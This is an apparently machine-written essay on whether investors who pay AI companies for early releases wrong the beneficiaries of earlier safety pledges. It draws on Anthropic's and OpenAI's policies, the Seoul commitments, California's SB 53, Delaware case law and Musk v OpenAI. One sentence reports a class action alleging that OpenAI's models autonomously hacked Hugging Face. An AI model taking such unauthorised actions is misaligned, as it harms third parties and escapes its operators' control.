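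England already has part of such a system. A lender that takes a charge from a company must register it within 21 days to be sure it will hold in a liquidation. The registration form includes a question about whether the charge restricts the company from granting further security that would rank equally with it or ahead of it, and the answer appears on the public register. But an unsecured lender like First Bank has no charge to register.

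### What careful lenders do

A careful lender starts by searching the register. According to Stevens & Bolton, a lender that sees a note of a negative pledge there has actual notice of it, even if it might truthfully have denied knowing of it before the search. Adsan Law's *Negative Pledge Clause in Singapore* (2021) describes not searching as dangerous, because these covenants are so common and the registered particulars usually mention them, although it cites English cases in which registration gave notice that a charge existed but not of its terms. A lender that deliberately avoids the register also risks a finding that it turned a blind eye.

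The lender can then read the covenant to see what it forbids. Some negative pledges cover one building, and others cover everything the borrower owns or will own. A lender that wants security over a different building can go ahead if the pledge is narrow but not if it is broad.

The lender will usually ask the borrower for a warranty, a contractual statement that the new loan doesn't conflict with any earlier agreement. If the lender has searched and found nothing, the warranty supports an honest belief that there will be no breach, as the employees' assurance did for De Winter. It does little to support that belief if the lender has already read a covenant that the new loan would breach. If the warranty is false, the lender can sue the borrower, but by then the borrower may have no money.

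Only the first lender's consent removes the problem, because then there is no breach to induce. Adsan Law reports that lenders usually consent, although the borrower needs consent from every lender with a relevant pledge, and some foreign banks don't have a practice of giving it. Taylor Wessing (2019), another law firm, advises a second lender to agree on repayment priority with the first before advancing any money. Asking for consent carries a risk, because if First Bank refuses, Second Bank can no longer say that it expected no objection. Adsan Law suggests that an unreasonable refusal might reduce the damages, but Second Bank would then be lending in reliance on an argument that the refusal was unreasonable.

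### Investors have votes instead of security

Much of this law does not apply to an equity investor, who buys shares and takes no security. The hospitals could not claim a lien, because the laboratory never set aside any asset for them. The investor's stake also does not lower the hospitals' priority for repayment, since shareholders get paid after creditors if a company fails.

The damages claim in *Mudge* is more relevant, because it depended on what the bank got Redding to do. But the company breaks its promise as soon as Second Bank takes security, whereas the laboratory breaks no promise when the investor buys shares, and it may still decide to wait until December. An investor who buys ordinary shares knowing about the hospitals has therefore done less than Second Bank. One who pays for a September release is much closer to Second Bank, because it has bargained for what the earlier promise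 forbids. That investor could protect itself as a careful lender would, by asking the hospitals for their consent before it pays.

The investor's votes also make its position riskier, because a shareholder can go on influencing the company for years, whereas a lender usually plays no further part once it has taken security. Suppose the investor holds 30 per cent of the votes and in July uses them to help replace directors who want to wait for the end of testing. It might then be liable for inducing the breach if it knew about the hospitals by July, even if it had never heard of them when it bought the shares.

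Taylor Wessing describes *Wolff v Trinity Logistics* (2018), in which shipping agents breached their own contract by repeatedly releasing goods to a clothing importer before it had paid for them. The importer became insolvent, and the English Court of Appeal held one of its directors personally liable because he had been the prime mover in the arrangement. An investor who pushes the new directors to release in September could be in that director's position, but an investor with the same influence who abstains, or votes for the directors who want to wait, is not.

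## Whether AI safety pledges count as earlier promises

An investor who knew of an AI company's safety pledge is an informed second promisee only if the pledge was a promise. In the invented case, the hospitals paid for six months of testing, and the laboratory agreed to provide it. Real AI companies have usually made their safety pledges in blog posts, policy documents and joint statements, without being paid to make them.

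Whether a safety pledge counts as an earlier promise depends partly on whom the company addressed, how definite its undertaking was, whether it kept a right to change it, and whether the pledge came before the investment. Five well-known pledges differ considerably on these points. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, and in 2023 it pledged a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and six signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026.

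### Looking for a promisee

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must for the beneficiaries of a trust, but humanity, unlike those beneficiaries, can't go to court to enforce the duty. Another clause concerns the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". That project would gain most from the clause, but nobody could have known in 2018 which project it would be.

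A company can still bind itself to people it could not have named. In the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), the makers of an inhaler advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using it as directed. They added that they had put £1,000 in a bank to show they were serious. When Louisa Carlill caught influenza and claimed the £100, the makers argued that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. The Court of Appeal held that they had made an offer to the whole world, which became a contract with anyone who did what the advertisement asked.

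Most safety pledges don't include a request for anyone to act. But OpenAI's announcement of the computing pledge, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), also advertised jobs for researchers and engineers on a new team. A researcher who turned down another job because of the promised computing power was in much the same position as Mrs Carlill.

The Seoul commitments have more obvious recipients, since the British and South Korean governments announced them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that the commitments "ensure" the companies will be transparent and accountable about their plans, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). People talk this way about something they are relying on. On Thomson's account, a promisee must accept the promise, and a government can do that far more easily than the public can.

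President Trump signed the accord at the White House alongside the companies' leaders, which makes his administration the most likely promisee. But Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes a passage in which the signatories commit to developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public".

Only the promisee can release a company from its pledge, so it matters whether the government or the public holds the claim. If the government holds it, the government can excuse the companies whenever it likes. If the public holds it, no official has obvious authority to give it up, and an investor could not rely on a minister's word that a company need not keep its pledge.

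### How much the companies undertook

OpenAI's computing pledge looks unusually definite because it contains a number. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It called the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most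 of the computing power in the fourth. In September, William Saunders, a former employee, testified to a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024).

By then a group of senators had asked OpenAI what it was doing to honour the pledge (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise over multiple years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 1 August 2024 that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*).

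Altman's version is broader than the original pledge. In 2023 OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Spending on that existing work would count towards the 20% under Altman's version, but it is hard to see how it could count as work on aligning superintelligence. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep even the original pledge if it leaves most of the spending until the end. Keeping it would also cost much less than it sounded, because the 20% applies only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

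A pledge can be a promise even if its timetable is unclear. Someone who promises to repay a loan over four years owes the money even if nobody has fixed the instalments. But an unclear timetable makes it harder to tell whether a later commitment conflicts with the pledge. If an investor had paid OpenAI in 2024 to use certain chips for a product, neither of them could have said for certain that this would break the pledge.

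The Charter's clause is fairly clear about what OpenAI must do, but not about when. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI also seems to be the one that judges whether a rival is value-aligned. So it is hard to identify a day on which OpenAI had to stop competing.

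The Seoul text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains a much stronger commitment. "In the extreme", companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, but should take advice from its home government where appropriate. The commitment therefore becomes definite only once a company publishes its thresholds, which the signatories undertook to do in time for the next summit, in France.

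The White House accord requires each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. These requirements do not limit when a company may release a model. So an investor who pays for a September release has not accepted a conflicting promise unless the company would have to skip the controls to meet that date.

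### A promisor that can rewrite its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Version 2.2 was the third revision since 2023.

A larger change came in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* explains that the company separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic no longer committed to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell short of the old standard. An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" makes some of its remaining commitments depend on what other companies do. The new version also added a roadmap of public safety goals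 and regular risk reports, some with outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the division between the company's own commitments and its recommendations to the industry.

If version 2.2 was a promise to the public, Anthropic could not ordinarily free itself by publishing version 3.0, just as the laboratory could not excuse itself from the hospitals' six months. Anthropic could do so only if the promise had included a right to revise from the start. Anthropic can fairly say that it did, because version 2.2 describes the company's approach to managing risk as "iterative" and readers could see that the policy had already changed several times.

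The limits on a company's right to change its safety pledge determine how far the pledge binds it. If the company may drop the pledge at any time and for any reason, it has promised nothing, and contract lawyers call such a promise illusory. If it must announce a change first, the pledge binds it until it makes that announcement.

The signatories in Seoul reserved the right to change their "approaches" to three broad outcomes, one of which is managing risks effectively, and promised to publish their reasons if they did. Read literally, this covers even the commitment not to deploy a dangerous model, because that commitment is in one of the paragraphs the text calls approaches. A company could then drop the clearest commitment in the document as long as it explained why and still managed its risks effectively in some other way.

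The Charter has no clause on revision, and its commitment to stop competing was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Two months earlier, Altman (2026) had set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* without repeating that commitment. He predicted that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, but he did not promise that it would stop. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that OpenAI reserves the right to change course under the fifth principle, adaptability, though Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why" the principles change. OpenAI has not said whether the new principles replace the Charter's clause, so a rival that came close to AGI now would have some reason to cite the clause.

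If a laboratory keeps the right to revise a pledge, a later promise to an investor may not conflict with it. Suppose the laboratory had pledged six months of testing to the public instead of the hospitals, and had kept the right to shorten the testing if it published its reasons. In August it could cut the period to three months, publish its reasons, and release the model on 1 September as it promised the investor, without breaking the pledge.

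Companies keep the right to revise their pledges for a particular reason, which the Seoul text identifies as "the evolving state of the science in this area". New evidence that three months of testing finds every serious fault would be a proper reason to shorten the testing period, but an investor's $100 million would not, and the laboratory could hardly publish it as one. Courts often require parties to use discretion under a contract in good faith, and the same seems right for a pledge. On this view, an investor who pays for the revision has accepted a promise that conflicts with the pledge, even though the pledge was open to revision.

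### When the investor came first

An investor can invest after one pledge and before another. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, the year after the Charter, and announced a much larger investment in January 2023, six months before the computing pledge. Google invested in Anthropic before the first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and Amazon announced its investment six days after. Anyone who invests in Anthropic now does so after the White House accord, but also after Anthropic dropped its stricter commitment to stop.

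Policy revisions complicate the order of promises. A commitment that Anthropic has carried over from one version of its policy to the next should keep its original date, since republishing a promise doesn't make it a new one. The roadmap and risk reports date only from version 3.0. Someone who invested in 2025 therefore did so after some parts of the current policy were adopted and before others.

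Suppose an investor pays a laboratory in January to release a model by 1 September, and in June a government asks the laboratory to pledge six months of testing. The investor is the first promisee, so the modest version of the first-in-time rule protects the investor against the later pledge. If the government knows about the January contract, it is the informed second promisee and has asked the laboratory to break its word. It might have an excellent reason to ask, but that reason would have to be the model's danger, not the pledge.

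This reversal probably matters less often than it might seem, because most early investors bought shares without being promised a release date. Directors must act loyally and carefully, but company law generally lets them decide when a product is ready. A later pledge to test models for longer may disappoint these shareholders without breaking a promise to them. An investor who bargained for a date, or for a fixed share of a company's computing power, has a stronger claim.

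### Policies or promises

Companies can argue that none of these pledges is a promise. People may announce an intention and later change their minds without wronging anyone, and a safety policy is arguably a detailed announcement of this kind. The Seoul text calls its commitments "voluntary". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House accord as one page long and deliberately light-touch, with only a vague mention of possible laws. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

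The lack of consequences for breaking a pledge is a weak argument that it isn't a promise, because most promises between friends have no stated penalty either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and safety advocates rightly objected that this is not the same as enforceable. But an undertaking that binds morally and not legally is what philosophers mean by a promise. Calling the pledges voluntary doesn't help the companies much either, because nearly all valid promises are voluntary when people make them.

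The better argument for calling them promises is that the companies wanted people to rely on them. Scanlon's Principle F, discussed earlier, applies when someone aims to give others an assurance that they want. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter's clause on assisting other projects, and a cap on shareholders' returns, as ways in which the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It would be odd to offer the clause as a reason for trust and then say that nobody should have counted on it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the accord that "this is a start". That suggests the companies meant to do at least what they had signed.

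Principle F also requires the company to have led people to expect a particular act, and the pledges differ most on this condition. The Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above a published threshold seems to meet it, as does version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy for as long as it was in force. The computing pledge plausibly meets it too, at least towards researchers who joined because of it. The Charter's clause is weaker because it leaves OpenAI so much to decide. The accord seems to be a promise to monitor and audit models, not to delay them.

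Even the best of these pledges gives less legal protection than the hospitals had. Inducing a breach is a tort only if there is a contract to break, and neither the public nor the governments in Seoul appear to have given the companies anything in return for the pledges. Courts sometimes enforce such a promise anyway when someone was harmed by relying on it. A researcher who gave up another job because of a pledge might qualify, but a member of the public who only felt reassured would not.

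### What California's law adds

California has made some published safety policies legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance.

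The Act requires a company to follow its framework while it is in force, which makes the framework more than a statement of intention. But the company still writes the framework and can change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The Act also doesn't cover every pledge. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The Charter's clause and the computing pledge don't become legal duties either, unless OpenAI writes them into its framework.

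Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the public does not acquire the kind of claim a promisee holds. Private parties may still try to use the Act in other ways. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, an AI company, cite the Act to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the models acted autonomously.

If an investor pays a laboratory for an early release, the laboratory may have to break the Act to keep its promise, unless it revises its framework first. But the penalty is small. If early release is worth $20 million to the investor, the two could pay a $1 million penalty and still have $19 million of that gain left.

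### A duty that needs no promise

A company has a duty not to expose people to unreasonable danger, whether or not it has pledged anything. If early release would be dangerous enough, that duty counts as an earlier commitment. The hospitals' patients had no claim under the laboratory's promise, but they would have one under this duty, without needing to have accepted anything.

The laboratory could not revise this duty by publishing a new policy, and the hospitals could not waive it on their patients' behalf. If the hospitals agree in July that three months of testing is enough, the laboratory's promise to them ends, but it must still withhold the model if the model is likely to give patients the wrong doses.

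The order of events also matters much less. The investor who paid in January did so before the June pledge, but the laboratory already had a duty to avoid endangering patients, so it never had a freedom to endanger them that it could sell. The transfer view is more convincing here than it was for two ordinary promises, and Grotius's exception for acts that are unlawful in themselves seems to apply. An investor that demands the release of a model it knows to be dangerous begins to resemble the villain in Thomson's coup, so its claim may be void, not merely outweighed.

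But every release carries some risk, and the duty forbids only unreasonable risk. A requirement to test for six months is definite, whereas people can disagree about whether releasing after three is unreasonably dangerous. A pledge can help settle this even if it is not a promise, because it shows what precautions the company thought necessary. A company that has called a safeguard essential will struggle to argue later that leaving it out was reasonable, unless it has learned something new. However, careful companies may pledge less if their pledges are used in this way.

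This duty also differs from a promise in what the investor must have known. It depends on whether the investor knew of the danger, not whether it knew of the pledge. An investor who saw alarming test results has the relevant knowledge even if it never read the pledge, while one who read the whole pledge may reasonably have believed that the model was harmless.

Some pledges go well beyond this duty. OpenAI does not endanger anyone merely by giving its alignment researchers fewer chips than it said it would, and companies have no general duty to help a competitor build AGI. If an investor paid to have those chips used for a new product, only the pledge itself could count as an earlier commitment.

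## What AI investors knew, and what the courts have asked about it

An investor's responsibility depends largely on what it knew when it invested, whether or not a safety pledge is a promise. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have had many warnings to read. American courts have considered how much an outsider must know to be liable, mostly in disputes about company takeovers but also in one about OpenAI.

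### What the investors could read

OpenAI has warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". When it set up its first commercial arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, it announced that its mission would come ahead of returns for investors, whose profits it capped. Sam Altman told Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes both statements in a pre-trial ruling on Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

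These warnings need some discounting, because four months later Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI LP and received rights to as much as $20 billion of its profits, which donors don't usually get. Still, an investor who had read the warnings could hardly claim to be surprised if OpenAI put its mission first.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Willison (2026) reports that the company's 2021 certificate of incorporation gave this purpose as developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

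On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, which an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The next day Axios pointed out in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that the company's public purpose might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anyone thinking of buying shares in the planned initial public offering (IPO) could therefore have known about that purpose.

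But an investor can know that a company has a public purpose without knowing that a particular release would break a particular duty. Registration statements have to describe the main risks to the business. A buyer who reads in one that safety work could hold up a product learns that a delay is possible, but not that the company owes anyone a delay. The public purpose doesn't give the public a claim either, since under Delaware's statute on these corporations, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit.

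### When there is no contract to break

The tort of inducing breach of contract doesn't help people who have no contract. But directors owe fiduciary duties to their company and its shareholders, and the people who run a charity must use its assets for its purposes. An outsider who knowingly helps them breach those duties can be liable for aiding and abetting.

Suppose the hospitals had given the laboratory $10 million to spend only on testing, instead of buying six months of testing. The laboratory's directors then spend the money preparing the September release that the investor has demanded. The hospitals may have created a charitable trust, which the directors have breached. If the investor knew the money was for testing and helped to divert it, the hospitals could try to sue the investor as well.

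According to the Restatement of trusts that Gonzalez Rogers follows, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. The state's attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, and so can someone with a special interest in it, but ordinary members of the public can't. In a 2005 California case, a donor had paid for a professorship of heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. The court let the donor sue the university's foundation for not meeting the terms of the gift.

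An aiding-and-abetting claim therefore removes one obstacle to enforcing a safety commitment, the lack of a contract, but the attorney general is still the only one who can sue on the public's behalf. A company that breaks a public pledge also has not necessarily breached a fiduciary duty, because its directors may have decided in good faith that the pledge no longer served the company.

### What a buyer must know in Delaware

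Delaware's rules are especially relevant because Anthropic and the OpenAI nonprofit are both Delaware corporations. To win a claim for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty there, a plaintiff must prove a fiduciary relationship, a breach of the fiduciary's duty, the defendant's knowing participation in the breach, and resulting damage. Knowing participation is usually the hardest of these to prove.

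In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), an investment bank was advising the board of the ambulance company Rural/Metro on a sale. The bank had its own interests in the deal and deliberately misled the directors, who breached their duty of care as a result. The Delaware Supreme Court held the bank liable even though it had duped the directors, because liability depended on whether the bank knew that its own conduct was wrongful. But the court also said that "actual or constructive knowledge" would be enough, which seemed to bring the standard close to constructive notice in land law.

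The court removed that possibility in *In re Mindbody* (2024), an opinion published by the Delaware Courts. Rick Stollmeyer, the chief executive of Mindbody, which sold software to gyms and beauty salons, wanted to sell the company and favoured one buyer, the private equity firm Vista. In early November 2018, about three weeks before Vista was formally invited to bid, it learned from Mindbody's banker that Stollmeyer wanted $40 a share, and from Stollmeyer himself that a sale was coming. The document that asked shareholders to approve the sale left out both tips. Vista's executives saw a summary of the relevant part beforehand, and one replied, "This works."

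The trial court ordered Vista to pay the shareholders $1 a share, more than $35 million in total, for aiding Stollmeyer's failure to disclose. The Supreme Court reversed. It accepted that Vista probably knew Stollmeyer was breaching his duty to the shareholders, but held that "passive awareness" is not substantial assistance. Vista had promised Mindbody in the merger agreement to point out such omissions. The court thought breaking this promise might make Vista liable to Mindbody, but not to Mindbody's shareholders. It did not decide whether Vista had helped Stollmeyer tilt the sale itself, because the shareholders had raised that claim too late.

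According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Continues to Narrow Aiding and Abetting Liability for Acquirers*, a buyer can now be liable for aiding and abetting only if it actually knows that the other company's directors or officers are breaching their duties and that its own conduct is wrongful.

A Delaware judge, Traynor (2025) (not the California Justice Traynor who decided *Minderhout*), applied this test to a much more aggressive buyer in *In re Columbia Pipeline Group, Inc. Merger Litigation*. The Canadian company TransCanada bought Columbia, an American pipeline company, in 2016. Columbia's chief executive and finance chief both wanted to retire, and the sale paid them about $17.9 million and $7.5 million more than they would otherwise have received. The trial judge found that these payments had influenced how they ran the sale, and that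 TransCanada should have realised this from their eagerness. The finance chief had told TransCanada's negotiator that Columbia's board was "freaking out" and wanted a deal. The trial judge held TransCanada liable for about $199 million.

The Supreme Court reversed this award too. Traynor wrote that the executives' eagerness was an ambiguous signal at best, since they had also rejected several offers above the market price. Actual knowledge has to be "clear and direct", although a plaintiff can prove it with circumstantial evidence.

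TransCanada had also promised Columbia not to bid for twelve months without a written invitation from Columbia's board, and the trial judge thought it had repeatedly broken that promise. Traynor thought this was not enough unless TransCanada also knew that Columbia's negotiators were breaching their own duties by letting it do so. But lawyers on both sides believed that the agreement allowed informal approaches.

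The requirement that a buyer know its own conduct is wrongful is generous to buyers. An investor could see that a company's directors were neglecting their duty and still escape liability if it sincerely thought it was entitled to drive a hard bargain. This resembles the English treatment of De Winter, whose muddled but honest belief protected him, and is much more lenient than the jury instruction in Texaco's case. Traynor's reason was that buyers owe their own shareholders the best price they can get and see little of what happens inside the other company. That is a good reason to protect a bidder who deals with the other side for a few months, but it is less convincing for an investor who has received a company's internal reports for years.

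Even in Delaware, a buyer may be liable if it creates or exploits a conflict of interest among the directors, or if it conspires with them. An investor who secretly paid the laboratory's directors to release the model in September is an obvious example. An investor who paid the laboratory itself would be in a much stronger position, unless it knew both that the directors were breaching a duty by agreeing and that asking them to agree was wrong.

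### Microsoft and OpenAI's donors

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He claimed that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He also claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by moving OpenAI's staff and intellectual property into a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them. OpenAI denied that Musk had attached these conditions to his gifts.

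Musk had also sued Microsoft for interfering with a contract. That claim depended on an unwritten contract between him and OpenAI, and it ended when he chose to pursue a different claim against OpenAI. That left aiding and abetting as the main question about Microsoft. Under California law, Musk had to show that Microsoft actually knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial help. Vague suspicion was not enough, but he could rely on circumstantial evidence that Microsoft must have known.

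Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent OpenAI's first blog post to colleagues the day after OpenAI was founded. A Microsoft presentation from August 2016 described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and named Musk as its co-chair. When Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about his plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

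Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. It also got an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. In September 2020 Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Notes of a Microsoft meeting the following month record a wish not "to get caught up in something" and Nadella's comment that the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on a "closed openai". Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021. In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more in January 2023.

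Microsoft answered there was no evidence that it knew of any breach of a duty to Musk. No witness had said that anyone told Microsoft of such a duty. OpenAI had stated in its 2019, 2021 and 2023 agreements with Microsoft that the agreements would not put OpenAI in breach of any obligation to a third party. OpenAI had not mentioned any agreement with Musk in its 2016 application for tax exemption.

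On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial. A judge at that stage must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion, and she found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had more than a vague suspicion. Microsoft's evidence contradicted Musk's account but was not enough to defeat the claim at that stage. Microsoft had disputed only its knowledge, so the ruling does not settle whether investing in a company amounts to substantial help.

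A jury might well have found for Microsoft. Scott was guessing in his email about what donors wanted, and donors can dislike a plan without having attached a condition that forbids it. Microsoft could also have read the plan to remove the nonprofit from control as an attempt to obey the law, because its stated purpose was to reduce "private benefit risk", which may refer to the tax rules that stop charities from serving private interests. OpenAI's assurances were at least as good as those De Winter received, since they were in writing.

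On the other hand, the assurances came from the party that wanted the money, and Microsoft could have asked Musk. The notes from October 2020 suggest that Microsoft knew he might object, which makes the case against it stronger for the 2021 and 2023 investments than for the 2019 one. But the 2019 agreement still matters because Microsoft was paying for a model to stay closed, which Musk said his gifts ruled out. In that respect Microsoft resembles the investor who pays for a September release. Musk would still have had to show that Microsoft knew about the condition. In Delaware he would also have had to show that Microsoft knew its own conduct was wrongful, and none of these documents proves that directly.

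In the same ruling, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, because Musk had not given anything directly to Microsoft. Musk could still ask for Microsoft's gains as a remedy for aiding and abetting. In the example of the $10 million gift, the hospitals might use the same remedy to claim the $20 million that the investor gained from an early release, even if they could not prove their own loss.

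### A verdict about dates

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). He had sued in August 2024, and the time limit for the breach of trust claim was three years. The jurors therefore did not need to consider the claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted. Their verdict was advisory, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted it as the court's own. She dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the others.

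The court never decided whether there had been a breach of trust or whether Microsoft knew of one. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the time limit depended on a question of fact and she thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's answer. Even a successful appeal on the time limit would only reopen the question about Microsoft.

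Musk's public complaint in September 2020 helps show that Microsoft knew he objected before it invested again. But his suit was in time only if he discovered the breach in August 2021 or later, and that complaint suggests he knew enough to sue eleven months earlier. The hospitals could easily face the same difficulty. If they protest publicly about a broken commitment, it will be harder for later investors to plead ignorance, but also for the hospitals to justify waiting years to sue.

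The trial was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, not safety pledges. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and told them what the case concerned.

### From the lead investor to the index fund

Most shareholders in AI companies know much less than Microsoft, which had years of private contact with OpenAI. To compare them, we can change the invented case so that the laboratory's contract with the hospitals is confidential and the laboratory lists its shares on a stock exchange in June. In its prospectus, the part of the registration statement that buyers receive, the laboratory says that it has agreed to outside testing that may delay some releases. In July it announces that it will release the model on 1 September.

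The lead investor, which invested before the listing, has read the contract and receives the testers' monthly reports, so it knows that a September release would be a breach. If it also demanded the September date, it has the knowledge and involvement that English law requires for inducing a breach. But its private access might also help it, if the laboratory's managers gave it the kind of assurance that protected De Winter.

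A fund that buys shares in the offering and relies on the prospectus knows about the testing agreement, but not how long the testing lasts. In a land case, that might be enough to require the fund to ask for the contract. It is not actual knowledge of a breach, though a fund that suspected one and deliberately avoided asking could have blind-eye knowledge of it. Although the fund's money goes to the laboratory, the fund isn't a second promisee, because it has asked only for shares and nobody has promised it a release date.

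A small buyer who sees the September date in the news and buys twenty shares on the exchange may never have heard of the testing. Reading the prospectus would make this buyer as well informed as the fund, but the buyer would still be paying another shareholder, not the laboratory. The share price may already allow for a delay, just as Axios thought some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because of its public purpose. But the buyer can pay that price without knowing about the delay.

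An index fund buys the laboratory's shares because they are in the index it follows. Its manager may employ analysts who know more about the laboratory than the first fund does, but their knowledge does not affect the decision to buy. Unlike the small buyer, an index fund may have enough votes to influence the company. Suppose it holds 8 per cent of the shares, and in August the hospitals send it a copy of their contract and ask for its help. It now knows what the lead investor knows about the contract. If it does nothing, it is only passively aware of the coming breach, as Vista was of Stollmeyer's breach. It can no longer claim to be only passively aware if it uses its votes to bring the release forward.

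## What an informed investor can still claim

If the laboratory waits until December, an investor who did not know of the earlier commitment to the hospitals could claim $20 million in expectation damages, enough to leave it as well off as if the release had come in September. An informed investor might get the same, less or nothing, depending on what the laboratory promised and how much the investor paid for that promise.

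### What the investor paid for the date

Suppose other investors bought identical stakes on the same day for $88 million each, with no promise about the release. The informed investor paid $100 million, so it paid $12 million for the promise of a September release. The table shows what that investor could claim if the model comes out in December. In one column, the hospitals insist on their six months. In the other, they agree in July to a September release, but the laboratory waits anyway.

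| The promise to the investor | Hospitals insist on six months | Hospitals agree to September |
|---|---|---|
| Void | No damages; perhaps the $12 million back | The same |
| Contains an exception for the hospitals | Nothing | $20 million |
| Binds, but yields to the hospitals' claim | Up to $20 million | $20 million |
| Binds in full | $20 million, and no duty to give way | $20 million |

If the promise is void, the laboratory took $12 million for a promise that did not bind it and has no good reason to keep the money. If the promise contains an exception, the investor got what it bought and cannot ask for the $12 million back, just as a homeowner whose house never burned cannot ask for the insurance premium back.

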